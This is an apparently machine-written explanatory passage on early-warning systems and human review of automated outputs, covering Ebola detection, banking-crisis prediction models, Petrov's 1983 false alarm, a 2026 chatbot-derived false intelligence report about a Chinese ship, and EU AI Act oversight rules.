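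If the epidemic began in mid-January, about 110 days passed before the alert reached WHO and ten more before the laboratory confirmed it. Instant verification would have saved only those ten days. They mattered because the epidemic was already spreading, but most of the delay came before anyone had asked WHO or the government to verify anything. Software that searches public text could have helped only if somebody had described the deaths in public. Congo's health minister said that the alert was slow because people believed the illness was mystical. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, a leading Congolese virologist, said that nurses, churches, community health workers and members of parliament should have raised it. A bishop raised the alert in the 1995 outbreak in the city of Kikwit.

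By 6 October, Congo had recorded 8,728 confirmed cases and 4,205 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). That month, Etien Luc Koua, who manages health emergency intelligence for WHO in Africa, told ICT&health that such systems had cut the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. Any such figure depends on the date given for an outbreak's start, and for Ituri that date has moved back by months since May. WHO's new target is that by 2030 every country can detect and understand a health threat within 24 hours of its appearance. To meet it in Ituri, someone would have had to report the first deaths, and a test that could detect the virus would have had to be available nearby.

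## Early warning of banking and company crises

A central bank that sees signs of a banking crisis may have a year or two to decide what to do, whereas a government has 24 hours to answer WHO about a suspected outbreak. That is enough time for a careful check, but banking crises are so rare that there are few past cases for building the models or learning to check them. Under international rules, national authorities calculate a warning figure by formula, make the decision themselves and are asked to explain it in public. Companies that use AI in a crisis have looser arrangements, and much less is known about how well those work.

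### Learning from 49 crises

An early-warning model uses figures such as lending growth, house and share prices, and interest rates to estimate the chance that a country will have a banking crisis within the next few years. Economists built the first such models in the 1990s after currency crises in emerging economies, according to *Operationalising the countercyclical capital buffer* (Detken, Weeken and colleagues, 2014), a study for the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which oversees the EU's financial system as a whole.

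Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, tested whether machine learning predicts financial crises better than older methods. Their data covered 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2016. They left out the world wars, most of the 1930s, the aftermath of each crisis and years with missing data, which reduced 2,499 country-years to 1,249. Of these, 95 fell one or two years before a crisis, representing only 49 crises. The task was to tell those 95 from the rest using 12 measures, including credit growth at home and abroad and the slope of the yield curve, which is the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates.

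The researchers split the data at random into five parts, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this 100 times. The best model averaged hundreds of decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions such as whether credit had grown by more than a certain amount. Its AUROC, the ranking measure also used for sepsis scores, was 0.87, compared with 0.82 for logistic regression, the standard statistical method. When both models were set to catch 80% of the pre-crisis years, the trees flagged 18% of the calm years and the regression flagged 31%. At those rates, the trees would flag about 76 pre-crisis years and 208 calm ones, so about 27% of their warnings would be right, versus about 18% for the regression.

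The trees missed six of the 49 crises, but whether Japan's counts as a miss depends on when it began. The database dates it to 1997, while other sources date it to 1992. The model gave Japan a high probability of crisis for much of the late 1980s and in the early 1990s. If the crisis began in 1997, all those warnings count as false alarms. If it began in 1992, any warnings for 1990 and 1991 would count as correct, because they fall within two years of the crisis, but the earlier ones would still be false alarms. As with sepsis, a model's measured accuracy depends partly on whose definition of the event is used.

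A random split also lets a model learn from crises that came later than the one it has to predict. Bluwstein and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, predicting each year from 1946 to 2016 using only data from earlier years. The trees' AUROC fell to 0.81 and the regression's to 0.79, and the differences between models could all have been due to chance. For the years up to 2003, the trees reached only 0.75. The researchers also cite a 2018 study in which logistic regression consistently beat machine learning. Machine learning's advantage in real forecasting is therefore still unproven.

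Crises come in clusters, so models can learn less from them than their number suggests. Of the 24 crises that the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, used to test its warning formula, nine began in 2007 or 2008. Bluwstein and colleagues treat each country and year as a separate observation, but nine countries hit by one global shock provide less information than nine unrelated crises. For the same reason, adding countries helps only to a degree. *Grouped fixed effects regularization for binary choice models* (2025) fits an early-warning model to 33 countries over 30 years, and still only 69 of its 990 observations, or 7%, are crises.

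Newer markets have even less history. *ASRI* (2026) presents a risk index for cryptocurrencies and tests it on four crises. With the alert threshold at 50, the index gave warning in the month before three of them and raised false alarms on 109 days. With the threshold at 70, it gave warning of two and raised false alarms on seven days. Some of the false alarms fell between the crises of 2022, when the market may have been fragile even though nothing collapsed.

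### How a model explains a warning

An official can't tell banks to raise billions because hundreds of decision trees voted for it. Bluwstein and colleagues explain each warning with Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the 12 measures. To find the contribution of credit growth, the method compares the prediction with and without it alongside every possible combination of the other measures, then takes a weighted average of the differences. The contributions add up exactly:

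Predicted probability = average prediction + contribution of measure 1 + … + contribution of measure 12

In a hypothetical case, the average prediction is 10%. Global credit growth adds 12 percentage points, domestic credit growth adds 8 and all other factors subtract 2, giving a predicted probability of 28%.

Before the 2008 crisis, global credit growth contributed most to the warnings for the United States and Sweden. For Spain, domestic credit was also important, which fits the country's housing bubble. Across the whole dataset, the slope of the global yield curve contributed most, followed by global credit growth. Credit growth below about 3% a year seemed mostly harmless.

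Like the X-ray overlays shown to clinicians, these explanations cannot prove that an estimate is right, but they can help the checker decide where to look. A Spanish supervisor who saw that domestic credit was behind the warning could have examined the banks' property loans, which were not in the model's data.

### Weighing missed crises against false alarms

Someone still has to decide how high a probability justifies a warning. Economists often do this with a loss function, which states how much a policymaker minds each kind of error. Alessi and Detken (2011), in *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles*, used one to rank warning signs for damaging asset price booms. In its simplest form, it is:

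L = θ × (share of crises missed) + (1 − θ) × (share of calm periods flagged)

The weight θ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a greater fear of missing a crisis. The best threshold minimizes L.

At a threshold of 9.6%, for example, Bluwstein and colleagues' trees miss 20% of pre-crisis years and flag 18% of calm ones. At a higher threshold, the trees miss 30% and flag 10%. The table gives L for both thresholds and for a policymaker who ignores the model and either never warns or always does.

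| θ | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Never warn | Always warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.186 | 0.160 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.190 | 0.200 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.198 | 0.280 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A policymaker with θ at 0.3 should choose the higher threshold and one with θ at 0.5 the lower, with the choice changing at about 0.44. At 0.9, warning every year is better than using either threshold, so this policymaker should either lower the threshold much further or take precautions all the time. *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises* defines a model's usefulness as the gain from using the model instead of ignoring it. At θ = 0.5, the gain is 0.5 − 0.19 = 0.31, and at 0.9 neither threshold gives a gain.

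The weight θ applies to the share of pre-crisis years missed and the share of calm years flagged, not to the number of errors. With 95 pre-crisis years and 1,154 calm ones, one missed pre-crisis year raises the first share about 12 times as much as one false alarm raises the second. Setting θ at 0.5 therefore makes a missed year about 12 times as bad as a false alarm, though a policymaker may think it treats them equally. Treating them equally would require a θ of about 0.08. Sarlin (2013) proposed a version of the function that accounts for how rare crises are.

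Analysts usually pick the threshold that would have given the smallest loss in past crises. *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction* finds that such thresholds change erratically as new data arrive, and that they fit past crises at the expense of predicting future ones. One of its proposals is to set the threshold from the policymaker's preferences alone, which amounts to the general rule of weighing false alarms against missed crises. But this rule relies on calibrated probabilities, and 49 crises are few for checking calibration.

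### The credit-to-GDP gap and guided discretion

Banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, or capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee introduced the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that authorities can require when lending grows too fast and release when banks come under stress. It normally ranges from 0% to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more.

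The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out how to calculate a reference value. An authority divides all credit to households and companies by the country's annual economic output (GDP). It then subtracts the long-term trend of that ratio, which it estimates with a standard smoothing method from the data available at the time:

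Gap = 100 × credit / GDP − trend

The reference buffer follows from the gap, in percentage points:

- Gap below 2: no buffer
- Gap from 2 to 10: buffer = 0.3125 × (gap − 2)
- Gap above 10: buffer = 2.5%

The Basel Committee wanted the lower threshold to be low enough that banks would start building the buffer two or three years before a crisis, but high enough that they wouldn't need one in normal times. It set the upper threshold so that the buffer would have reached its maximum before the worst past crises.

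| Quarter | Credit, % of GDP | Trend | Gap | Reference buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2004 | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0% |
| Q3 2004 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| Q1 2006 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| Q3 2007 (crisis begins) | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| Q1 2009 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The formula would have called for a buffer three years before the crisis and for the full amount when it began. But it would still have called for the full amount in early 2009, when banks needed to use the buffer to absorb losses.

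Under an arrangement known as guided discretion, the authority must calculate the gap and publish it regularly, but it may give other evidence more weight. It decides at least every quarter and must explain what information it used and how. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), the current text, keeps these principles and warns against relying on the measure "mechanistically". EU law adopted the same approach in 2014. Detken and colleagues suggest treating a breach of a threshold as a trigger for discussion, so a human stays in the loop.

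### The case for discretion

Regulators need discretion mainly because the credit-to-GDP gap is sometimes misleading. It rises when GDP falls, even if nobody is borrowing more, which partly explains its rise in Britain in early 2009. It can also fall too early. In Japan, the gap averaged nearly 12 points three years before the crisis that the Basel Committee dates to late 1992, but only 2.5 points in the final year, when the formula would have set almost no capital buffer.

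The gap also measures only domestic borrowing, but banks can lose money abroad. In the year before the 2007 crisis, Germany's gap averaged −11, and the formula would have required no buffer for domestic lending. It would have missed the crises in Switzerland in 2007 and Japan in 2008 as well. Someone who knew what foreign assets the banks held could have seen the danger.

A country's financial system may also change so much that its past is a poor guide. In central and eastern Europe, lending expanded rapidly in the 1990s as countries left central planning, and Detken and colleagues had little data from there. They found that the credit gap was the best single warning sign for the EU as a whole. Adding other measures, such as property prices and households' debt payments, improved the warnings and reduced false alarms. Officials can also check the gap against these measures.

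Human judgment matters even more in deciding when to release the countercyclical capital buffer. The credit-to-GDP gap is a poor signal for that decision. Market measures, such as the interest rates banks charge each other, do better, but many of those data series are so short that the results rest largely on the 2008 crisis, which is too little evidence for a reliable rule.

### The case against it

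Discretion makes it easy to do nothing. A higher buffer imposes a cost on banks immediately, during a boom when nothing seems wrong, and its benefit may be years away. If the precaution works, there may be no crisis to prove it was necessary. Bluwstein and colleagues similarly note that some of their model's false alarms may have been real dangers that policy averted. The Basel Committee acknowledges an "inaction bias" in its current text and suggests that tools aimed at a single sector, such as housing, might reduce it.

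In *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, Döme and Sigmund examined the buffers that European authorities set between late 2014 and the end of 2023. The decisions depended mainly on whether the authority had a policy of keeping some buffer in normal times, and also on how the country funds its bank supervision. They followed neither the Basel formula nor the additional variables that the ESRB recommends. If officials were using their discretion to weigh local evidence about credit, the recommended variables should have had some influence.

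Döme and Sigmund also calculate what would have happened if authorities had followed the formula before 2008. European banks would have built up almost €290 billion in extra capital by 2006, more than the roughly €240 billion that EU governments later spent on supporting the financial sector. This comparison overstates how well the formula would have worked, because the Basel Committee chose the thresholds after seeing that crisis. The extra capital would also have been spread unevenly across countries. Spain's gap averaged 36 points in 2006, so the formula would have set the maximum buffer there and none in Germany.

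Even an authority that is willing to act faces delays. Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, which can use up much of a warning that comes one or two years ahead. When Bluwstein and colleagues tried predicting crises up to four years in advance, the trees' AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.83.

At the end of 2019, just before the pandemic, countercyclical capital buffers in the EU amounted to only 0.3% of risk-weighted assets, according to the ECB's *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build up resilience*. Inaction explains only part of this. Many countries had a negative credit gap between 2015 and 2019, so the formula would not have required a buffer, and no measure of credit could have predicted the pandemic.

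Authorities have responded by relying less on warnings. By the end of 2023, nine of the countries that Döme and Sigmund studied, including Sweden, Ireland and the Netherlands, had a policy of keeping a positive buffer even when risks were neither high nor low. The Basel Committee allows this but does not require it. These authorities behave like the policymaker with θ at 0.9 in the loss function, who does better by always taking some precaution than by waiting for a signal. This is sensible for a model based on 49 crises, as long as the permanent buffer is small enough not to hold back useful lending.

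### Warnings about single banks

Individual banks fail more often than whole banking systems, so models of bank failure have more data to learn from. *Failing Banks* (2025) tested whether a bank's financial condition still predicts failure in a panic, when frightened creditors may also pull their money out of sound banks. The predictions ranked banks about as well in major crises as at other times. A supervisor with limited staff can therefore use such a ranking to decide which banks to inspect first, even in a crisis. The inspections then provide evidence that the model lacks.

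The best warning signs for one bank may differ from those for a whole system. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Interbank Contagion Surveillance* (2026), a study of US banks, found that profit relative to assets was the strongest predictor of distress. The Basel Committee found that bank profits were an inconsistent signal of system-wide crises, and in the United States profits rose through the stress of the early 1990s. *Enhancing Bankruptcy Prediction of Banks through Advanced Machine Learning Techniques* (2025) reports that three fairly simple methods made accurate predictions for rural banks. None of these studies measured whether supervisors who saw the predictions made better decisions.

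### Ten Italian firms

Outside banking, few companies have a public formula or a duty to explain departures from it. In *Rethinking Business Continuity*, lo Conte, Sancetta and Antonini (2025) studied what managers do with AI output under those conditions. They chose ten large and medium-sized Italian firms in energy, manufacturing, logistics, finance and healthcare that had used AI tools in crises between 2020 and 2024. Over eight months they interviewed staff and read internal documents. At three of the firms they also watched the tools in use and analysed user logs.

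The central idea is interpretive capacity, also called "critical interpretability", which is the ability to question AI outputs, put them in context and manage them ethically. It is a property of people and the organisation, whereas engineers usually speak of interpretability as a property of the model. A firm with a fully transparent model could still have little interpretive capacity if nobody dared to contradict the model.

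In one case, an energy company's AI underestimated peak demand during politically driven surges, and operators overrode it. Emergency staff at a healthcare organisation routinely changed the AI's triage recommendations to account for sudden patient arrivals and ethical concerns. At two other firms, staff trusted their dashboards blindly during cybersecurity and logistics crises and stepped in late, and the firms recovered more slowly than they might have.

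A utility's AI projected the wrong flood zones, and the utility sent out too few people. The company later discovered that the AI had been trained without recent terrain data. To correct the projection, a sceptical reviewer would also have needed a current map or knowledge of the ground, and the authority to send more crews. No unit took responsibility afterwards. Lo Conte and colleagues found similar confusion elsewhere, because technical teams owned the systems while business units made the decisions.

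Staff at the firms with rigid hierarchies or isolated technical teams often lacked the confidence to question the AI or did not understand how it worked. Some feared blame for challenging it. One bank in the study trained its staff to "challenge the model" in simulated emergencies. Three firms required both the system and a person to approve any high-impact decision. Requiring both approvals protects against a rash recommendation, but it would protect against an overly calm one, like the flood projection, only if someone also reviewed decisions not to act.

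Ten cases can show that these things happen and suggest how, but not how often they happen or how much interpretive capacity improves a firm's chances. Lo Conte and colleagues chose the firms for variety and acknowledge that results from Italy in those years may not apply elsewhere. They report no figures for overrides or recovery times. All ten firms used AI, so the study can't compare them with firms that managed a crisis without it.

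The larger difficulty is that the researchers knew how each crisis had turned out, and the outcome can determine whether an override looks like good judgement or stubbornness. The published cases include successful overrides and harmful deference, but no manager who overruled a correct recommendation. The diagnostic experiments with doctors suggest that such mistakes are common. A firm could find out how often its managers make them by recording every recommendation, the manager's decision and the outcome, including when the manager agreed.

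## False military warnings in 1983 and 2026

Managers at the Italian firms knew when a forecast came from an AI system and could decide how far to trust it. US officers who prepared to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026 apparently did not know that their intelligence was based on a chatbot's output. According to CNN, the chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo, and officials discovered this only when military aircraft were already in the air. In September 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, rejected a false warning of an American nuclear attack. He knew that a computer had produced the warning, and he had some evidence that it was wrong.

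### What the satellite saw

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow that received early-warning satellite signals. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), his centre had to validate any warning of an attack and forward it to the main early-warning command. Ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which gave Soviet leaders at most 15 minutes' notice. The satellites watched American missile fields for launches, which could extend the notice to about 30 minutes. Relations with the West were tense. The United States was planning to place new missiles in Europe, and Soviet leaders worried that a coming NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was a cover for an invasion.

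A siren went off and the word "launch" appeared on a red screen. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Four more alerts followed, and the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

The most likely cause is sunlight, though Forden and colleagues present this as an informed guess. The satellite on duty, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 km up and detected missiles by the infrared glow of their exhaust. It viewed the missile fields at a grazing angle, so sunlight reflected from the ground passed through a lot of air, which absorbed much of it. But there were probably high clouds above Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, and light reflected from them passes through much less air. The sun, clouds and satellite also lined up, as they can near the autumn equinox, so the clouds acted like mirrors and reflected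 many times more light than usual toward the satellite.

As other clouds began to reflect sunlight, the computer counted more launches. The five alerts had a common cause, so the later ones added almost no evidence to the first. Similarly, the Nevada seismic stations agreed because they shared a communications fault. Petrov said that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the system confirmed it. If all of those checks examined the same satellite's signal, passing them showed only that the signal was strong.

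Soviet engineers apparently fixed this the next year by assigning a satellite in a different orbit, above the eastern Atlantic, to watch the same missile fields, so that at least one satellite would always have a view free of reflections.

### Petrov's evidence

Petrov had less independent evidence than the story usually suggests, and some of it may have come too late to help him.

| Evidence | When he had it | Independent of the satellite? | Suggested |
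|---|---|---|---|
| "Highest" reliability rating | At once | No | Attack |
| Four further launches | Within minutes | No | Attack |
| Belief that a real attack would be massive | Beforehand | Yes | False alarm |
| Doubts about the new system | Beforehand | Yes | False alarm |
| Operators who saw no missiles | Before he decided | Unclear | False alarm |
| Nothing on ground radar | Up to 15 minutes after the alert | Yes | False alarm |

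Physics Today notes that ground radar was more reliable than the satellites and showed nothing unusual, but it would have detected incoming missiles some minutes later than the satellites. By Forden and colleagues' figures, warheads would have come into radar view about 15 minutes after launch. If Petrov decided before then, the empty radar screen was not evidence of a false alarm, because it would also have been empty in a real attack.

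Accounts also differ about the operators. The BBC calls them "satellite radar operators", while Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that Petrov checked for visual confirmation of the launch. If the operators were watching pictures from the same satellite, they were only partly independent of the computer, although they were looking for a missile while the program measured brightness.

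Petrov also knew the warning system well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning its programs. The system had entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready, so this was its first autumn equinox in operation. Petrov distrusted the alert partly because it was so strong and clear. He doubted that a real target could have passed every check under those conditions.

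Petrov's best-known argument was that nobody would start a war with just five missiles. A calculation with invented figures shows how much this argument could change an officer's judgment. Suppose that a real attack would appear as only five missiles one time in 100, and that a false alarm would do so half the time. Seeing five missiles then divides the odds of a real attack by 50. An officer who was 98% sure of an attack before counting the missiles (odds of 49 to 1) would then think an attack about as likely as not.

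Thirty years later, Petrov put the odds that the alarm was false at 50-50 and admitted that he had never been absolutely sure. His argument from the small number of missiles also assumed that American planners thought as his instructors expected, but a surprise strike on Soviet command posts might have needed only a few. He knew he had been right only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

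The check also depended on who was on duty. Petrov was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, and he believed that any of the others would have confirmed the attack. Officers had little incentive to question an alarm, since passing it on followed the rules and left the responsibility to someone else. Investigators questioned Petrov's conduct, and he received a reprimand, officially for mistakes in the logbook. He thought they wanted a scapegoat for a system that had gone into service too early.

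### Whether Petrov prevented a war

Petrov telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction, though popular accounts often say he kept the alert from his superiors. The alert may already have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov remembered people there calling him for more information. If so, he had a human-on-the-loop role at most, because the warning would have continued up the chain even if he had done nothing.

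Historians disagree about what would have happened if he had confirmed it. The BBC says that Soviet protocol called for a nuclear response and that retaliation would have been almost certain in the climate of 1983. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, also thought that leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, disputes this because the Soviet procedure had several more steps:

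1. The early-warning system raised an alarm and classified it, for example as a single target or a massive launch. Lower command centres may have had to confirm it before it reached the General Staff.
2. The duty officer at the General Staff set up a conference call, which probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agreed, they sent a "preliminary command". This opened the channels for a launch order, which the forces were physically unable to carry out in peacetime, but it did not launch anything.
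4. The General Staff waited for positive confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders could then order a launch or decide against one. They might not have responded even to a single explosion, on the assumption that it was an accident.

Sunlight on clouds could have got through the first three steps but not the fourth. The Soviet Union had chosen to retaliate after surviving an attack rather than launch on warning alone. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

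Podvig's argument about procedure is strong, but he concedes that the Soviet record is fragmentary and comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The system did technically allow a launch on warning, and frightened leaders do not always follow a plan. The most defensible conclusion is that Petrov stopped a false alarm that other steps in the process could also have stopped. A confirmed alarm could still have led to a preliminary command, and that autumn American forces might have noticed Soviet forces becoming more ready.

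The procedure also explains why it was sensible to reject the warning at even odds. Confirming it would have been right only if missing a real attack was worse than endorsing a false one. Missing a real attack would have left Soviet leaders some minutes less to prepare, since radar would have given a second warning and enough missiles would have survived to retaliate. The main exception was a strike that killed the leaders first, because the backup command posts could not act without the preliminary command. Endorsing a false warning, by contrast, risked starting a nuclear war.

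### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began preparing to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

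The report came from an analyst at US Special Operations Command. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel*, the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

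Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were flying when officials examined the report more closely. They found that an AI chatbot had helped produce it and was wrong about the cargo. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

Everything public about the incident comes from four people CNN did not name. Ynetnews credits the details about personnel and aircraft to all four, but Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* credits the preparations for boarding to only two of them. Neither Special Operations Command Pacific nor the Pentagon answered CNN's questions. Other outlets, including The Straits Times in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), repeated the story but relied on CNN, so their reports do not confirm it.

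CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The difference may not matter much, because a former senior official told the network that the internal tools are mostly copies of the commercial ones. CNN also could not find out what the ship was actually carrying, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot confused two similar materials, as a hurried person might, or invented a connection. They also don't know whether the chatbot expressed any doubt that the analyst left out.

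The largest gap is how the error came to light. Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that CNN's story does not explain this. If a compulsory review before every boarding caught the mistake, the human check worked, though dangerously late. If it was caught because one officer happened to ask where the claim came from, the next false report might get through. One of CNN's sources said that the error was not an isolated case.

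### How a report loses its source

The two warnings differ most in what their readers knew.

| | Soviet alarm, 1983 | Ship report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the error | Satellite and computer | Chatbot interpreting intelligence on a cargo manifest |
| What the reader saw | A computer alarm | A standard intelligence report |
| Evidence against it | Small number of missiles, later the empty radar screens | Unknown, but probably the manifest itself |
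| Reader's reason for doubt | A new system with known flaws | Apparently none until the late review |
| Response before the error emerged | None that Petrov had endorsed | Personnel ready to board, aircraft in the air |

Petrov could consider what might cause a satellite to falsely detect a launch. The officials who read the ship report apparently did not know that a chatbot was involved, so they could not consider what errors it might have made. The report's standard format suggested that an analyst had read and weighed the sources.

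Readers can't check a system's output against outside evidence unless they know the system was used. An official who knew that a chatbot had interpreted one entry in a manifest could have asked a specialist to reread that entry, which might have taken minutes. Without that knowledge, an official could learn nothing more about the cargo by rereading the finished report. The analyst had at least seen the question and the chatbot's answer, but everyone further down the chain had less to go on. Based on the published account, the armed boarding party might have been the first people to check the cargo itself.

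Unlabelled reports can mislead even readers who judge their sources well on average. Suppose that 90% of ordinary reports of a certain kind are right, but only 50% of those that rely on a chatbot's interpretation. If one report in ten is of the chatbot kind and nobody can tell which, a reader should give each report this chance of being right:

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%

The 86% figure is calibrated across all the reports, but it is far too high for each one that relies on a chatbot. If boarding the wrong ship were four times as harmful as letting a guilty one pass, boarding would be justified when the probability of guilt was above 80%. A reader using the 86% figure would then board after every report, including those that are right no more than half the time.

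As chatbot use grows, sound intelligence becomes unusable too. Once more than a quarter of the reports are chatbot-based, average accuracy falls below 80% and the reader should act on none of them, even though most still come from the group that is right 90% of the time. If analysts stated in each report how they reached their conclusions, the reader could act on the ordinary reports and send the chatbot-based ones back for checking.

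The share of chatbot reports is likely to rise. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced a strategy to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different instructions, and that there is no single standard for verifying the output. Veteran intelligence officers added that AI increases the pressure to publish quickly and that younger analysts may trust it too easily.

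Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to mention how uncertain their data were. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. A chatbot can also produce a polished report whether or not anyone has done the work behind it, so good presentation becomes a weaker sign of care.

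Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias, which also led doctors in experiments to accept planted errors. That may describe the analyst, although nobody has said what checks the analyst made. It fits the later readers poorly, because they could hardly have trusted AI too much without knowing it had been used. Training them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless the report had disclosed its use.

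According to accounts of the US strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war, the people who chose targets received outdated information. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children, according to Keating. CNN's sources, cited by Air Force Times, said the coordinates came from Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that investigators found an analyst's note that others had missed and systems that did not exchange data. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quotes sources who blame people, not AI.

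### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 the White House announced that presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is a political commitment, not a treaty, and created no inspections or penalties. Biden left office two months later. Keating, writing in October 2026, still cites it as expressing a principle that nearly everyone accepts.

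In the 1980s, Soviet planners discussed automating the decision to launch nuclear missiles. Podvig describes Perimeter, a Soviet backup system that used special missiles to transmit launch orders directly to silos. In an arrangement known as the Dead Hand, a reserve command post would have ordered a launch automatically, perhaps with no human in the loop, once it had confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. The planners also discussed telling the enemy when they had switched the Dead Hand on. Too few leaders supported the arrangement, and by Podvig's account Perimeter never operated that way.

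A computer with launch authority could also have caused a catastrophe in September 1983. The alarm had the highest reliability rating and had passed every automatic check, so a program that launched on that basis would have fired at a country that had not attacked. Requiring a person to make the decision prevents a program from launching on a false alarm by itself.

Keating objects that a human decision is little protection when the information behind it is false. Everyone involved in the ship incident could have fully followed the 2024 principle, since people wrote the report, believed it and prepared the operation, and no software had authority over any weapon. A confrontation at sea between two nuclear powers could then have led to a crisis in which other AI-assisted reports would have shaped what their leaders believed.

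Knowing that a machine produced the information does not guarantee that people will check it properly either. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli magazine *+972* that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that picked bombing targets in Gaza, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Like those soldiers, Petrov knew that his information came from a machine, but he also had reasons to think that the alarm was false and was willing to accept the blame if he was mistaken.

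*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on Podvig's website, attributes the danger to AI's hidden reasoning. Since people normally don't know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, they can't be certain that its assessment of a nuclear crisis is correct. Explanations would help, but Petrov judged the alarm correctly without one. He did not know that sunlight had set it off, and he needed evidence about whether missiles had been launched, which an explanation of the program's reasoning could not provide.

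Chinese analysts have used the ship incident to call for more cooperation. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University on the risks of putting speed ahead of verification. The newspaper has an obvious interest in publicizing an American mistake, but the 2024 statement does cover only the order to use nuclear weapons, not the intelligence that could bring two countries close to giving that order.

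Russia's published doctrine may also have weakened the check that mattered most in the Soviet procedure. Since 2020 it has allowed nuclear use based on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 amendment extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep an attacker guessing, and that the basic procedure has probably not changed. If Russian leaders did launch on warning alone, people would still make the decision, but before any explosion could show whether the warning was true.

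## European and US rules on checking AI outputs

Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not specify what those humans must know or be able to check. The European Union's AI Act is more specific about civilian systems. From December 2027, people must be able to understand, question and overrule the systems it classes as high-risk. When deciding whether to regulate medical software as a device, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers whether a clinician could check its recommendations. Software that leaves no time to check counts as a device. Critics of human oversight rules doubt that people can do this checking.

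### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and on deployers, which use them. Article 14 covers human oversight. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- "remain aware" of automation bias
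- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The provider must enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had all taken a 20-hour course on judging AI output, and they still accepted planted errors. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes responsibility for this problem as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning on the screen or in the manual, but the hospital or ambulance service decides how many alerts each person handles.

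A stop button suits a machine that acts by itself. If someone switches off an alert system, staff receive no alerts, just as they would if it had found nothing wrong. Copenhagen's dispatchers had this problem when their software was down for a quarter of all calls. A safe state for an alert system would have to include a clear notice that it is off.

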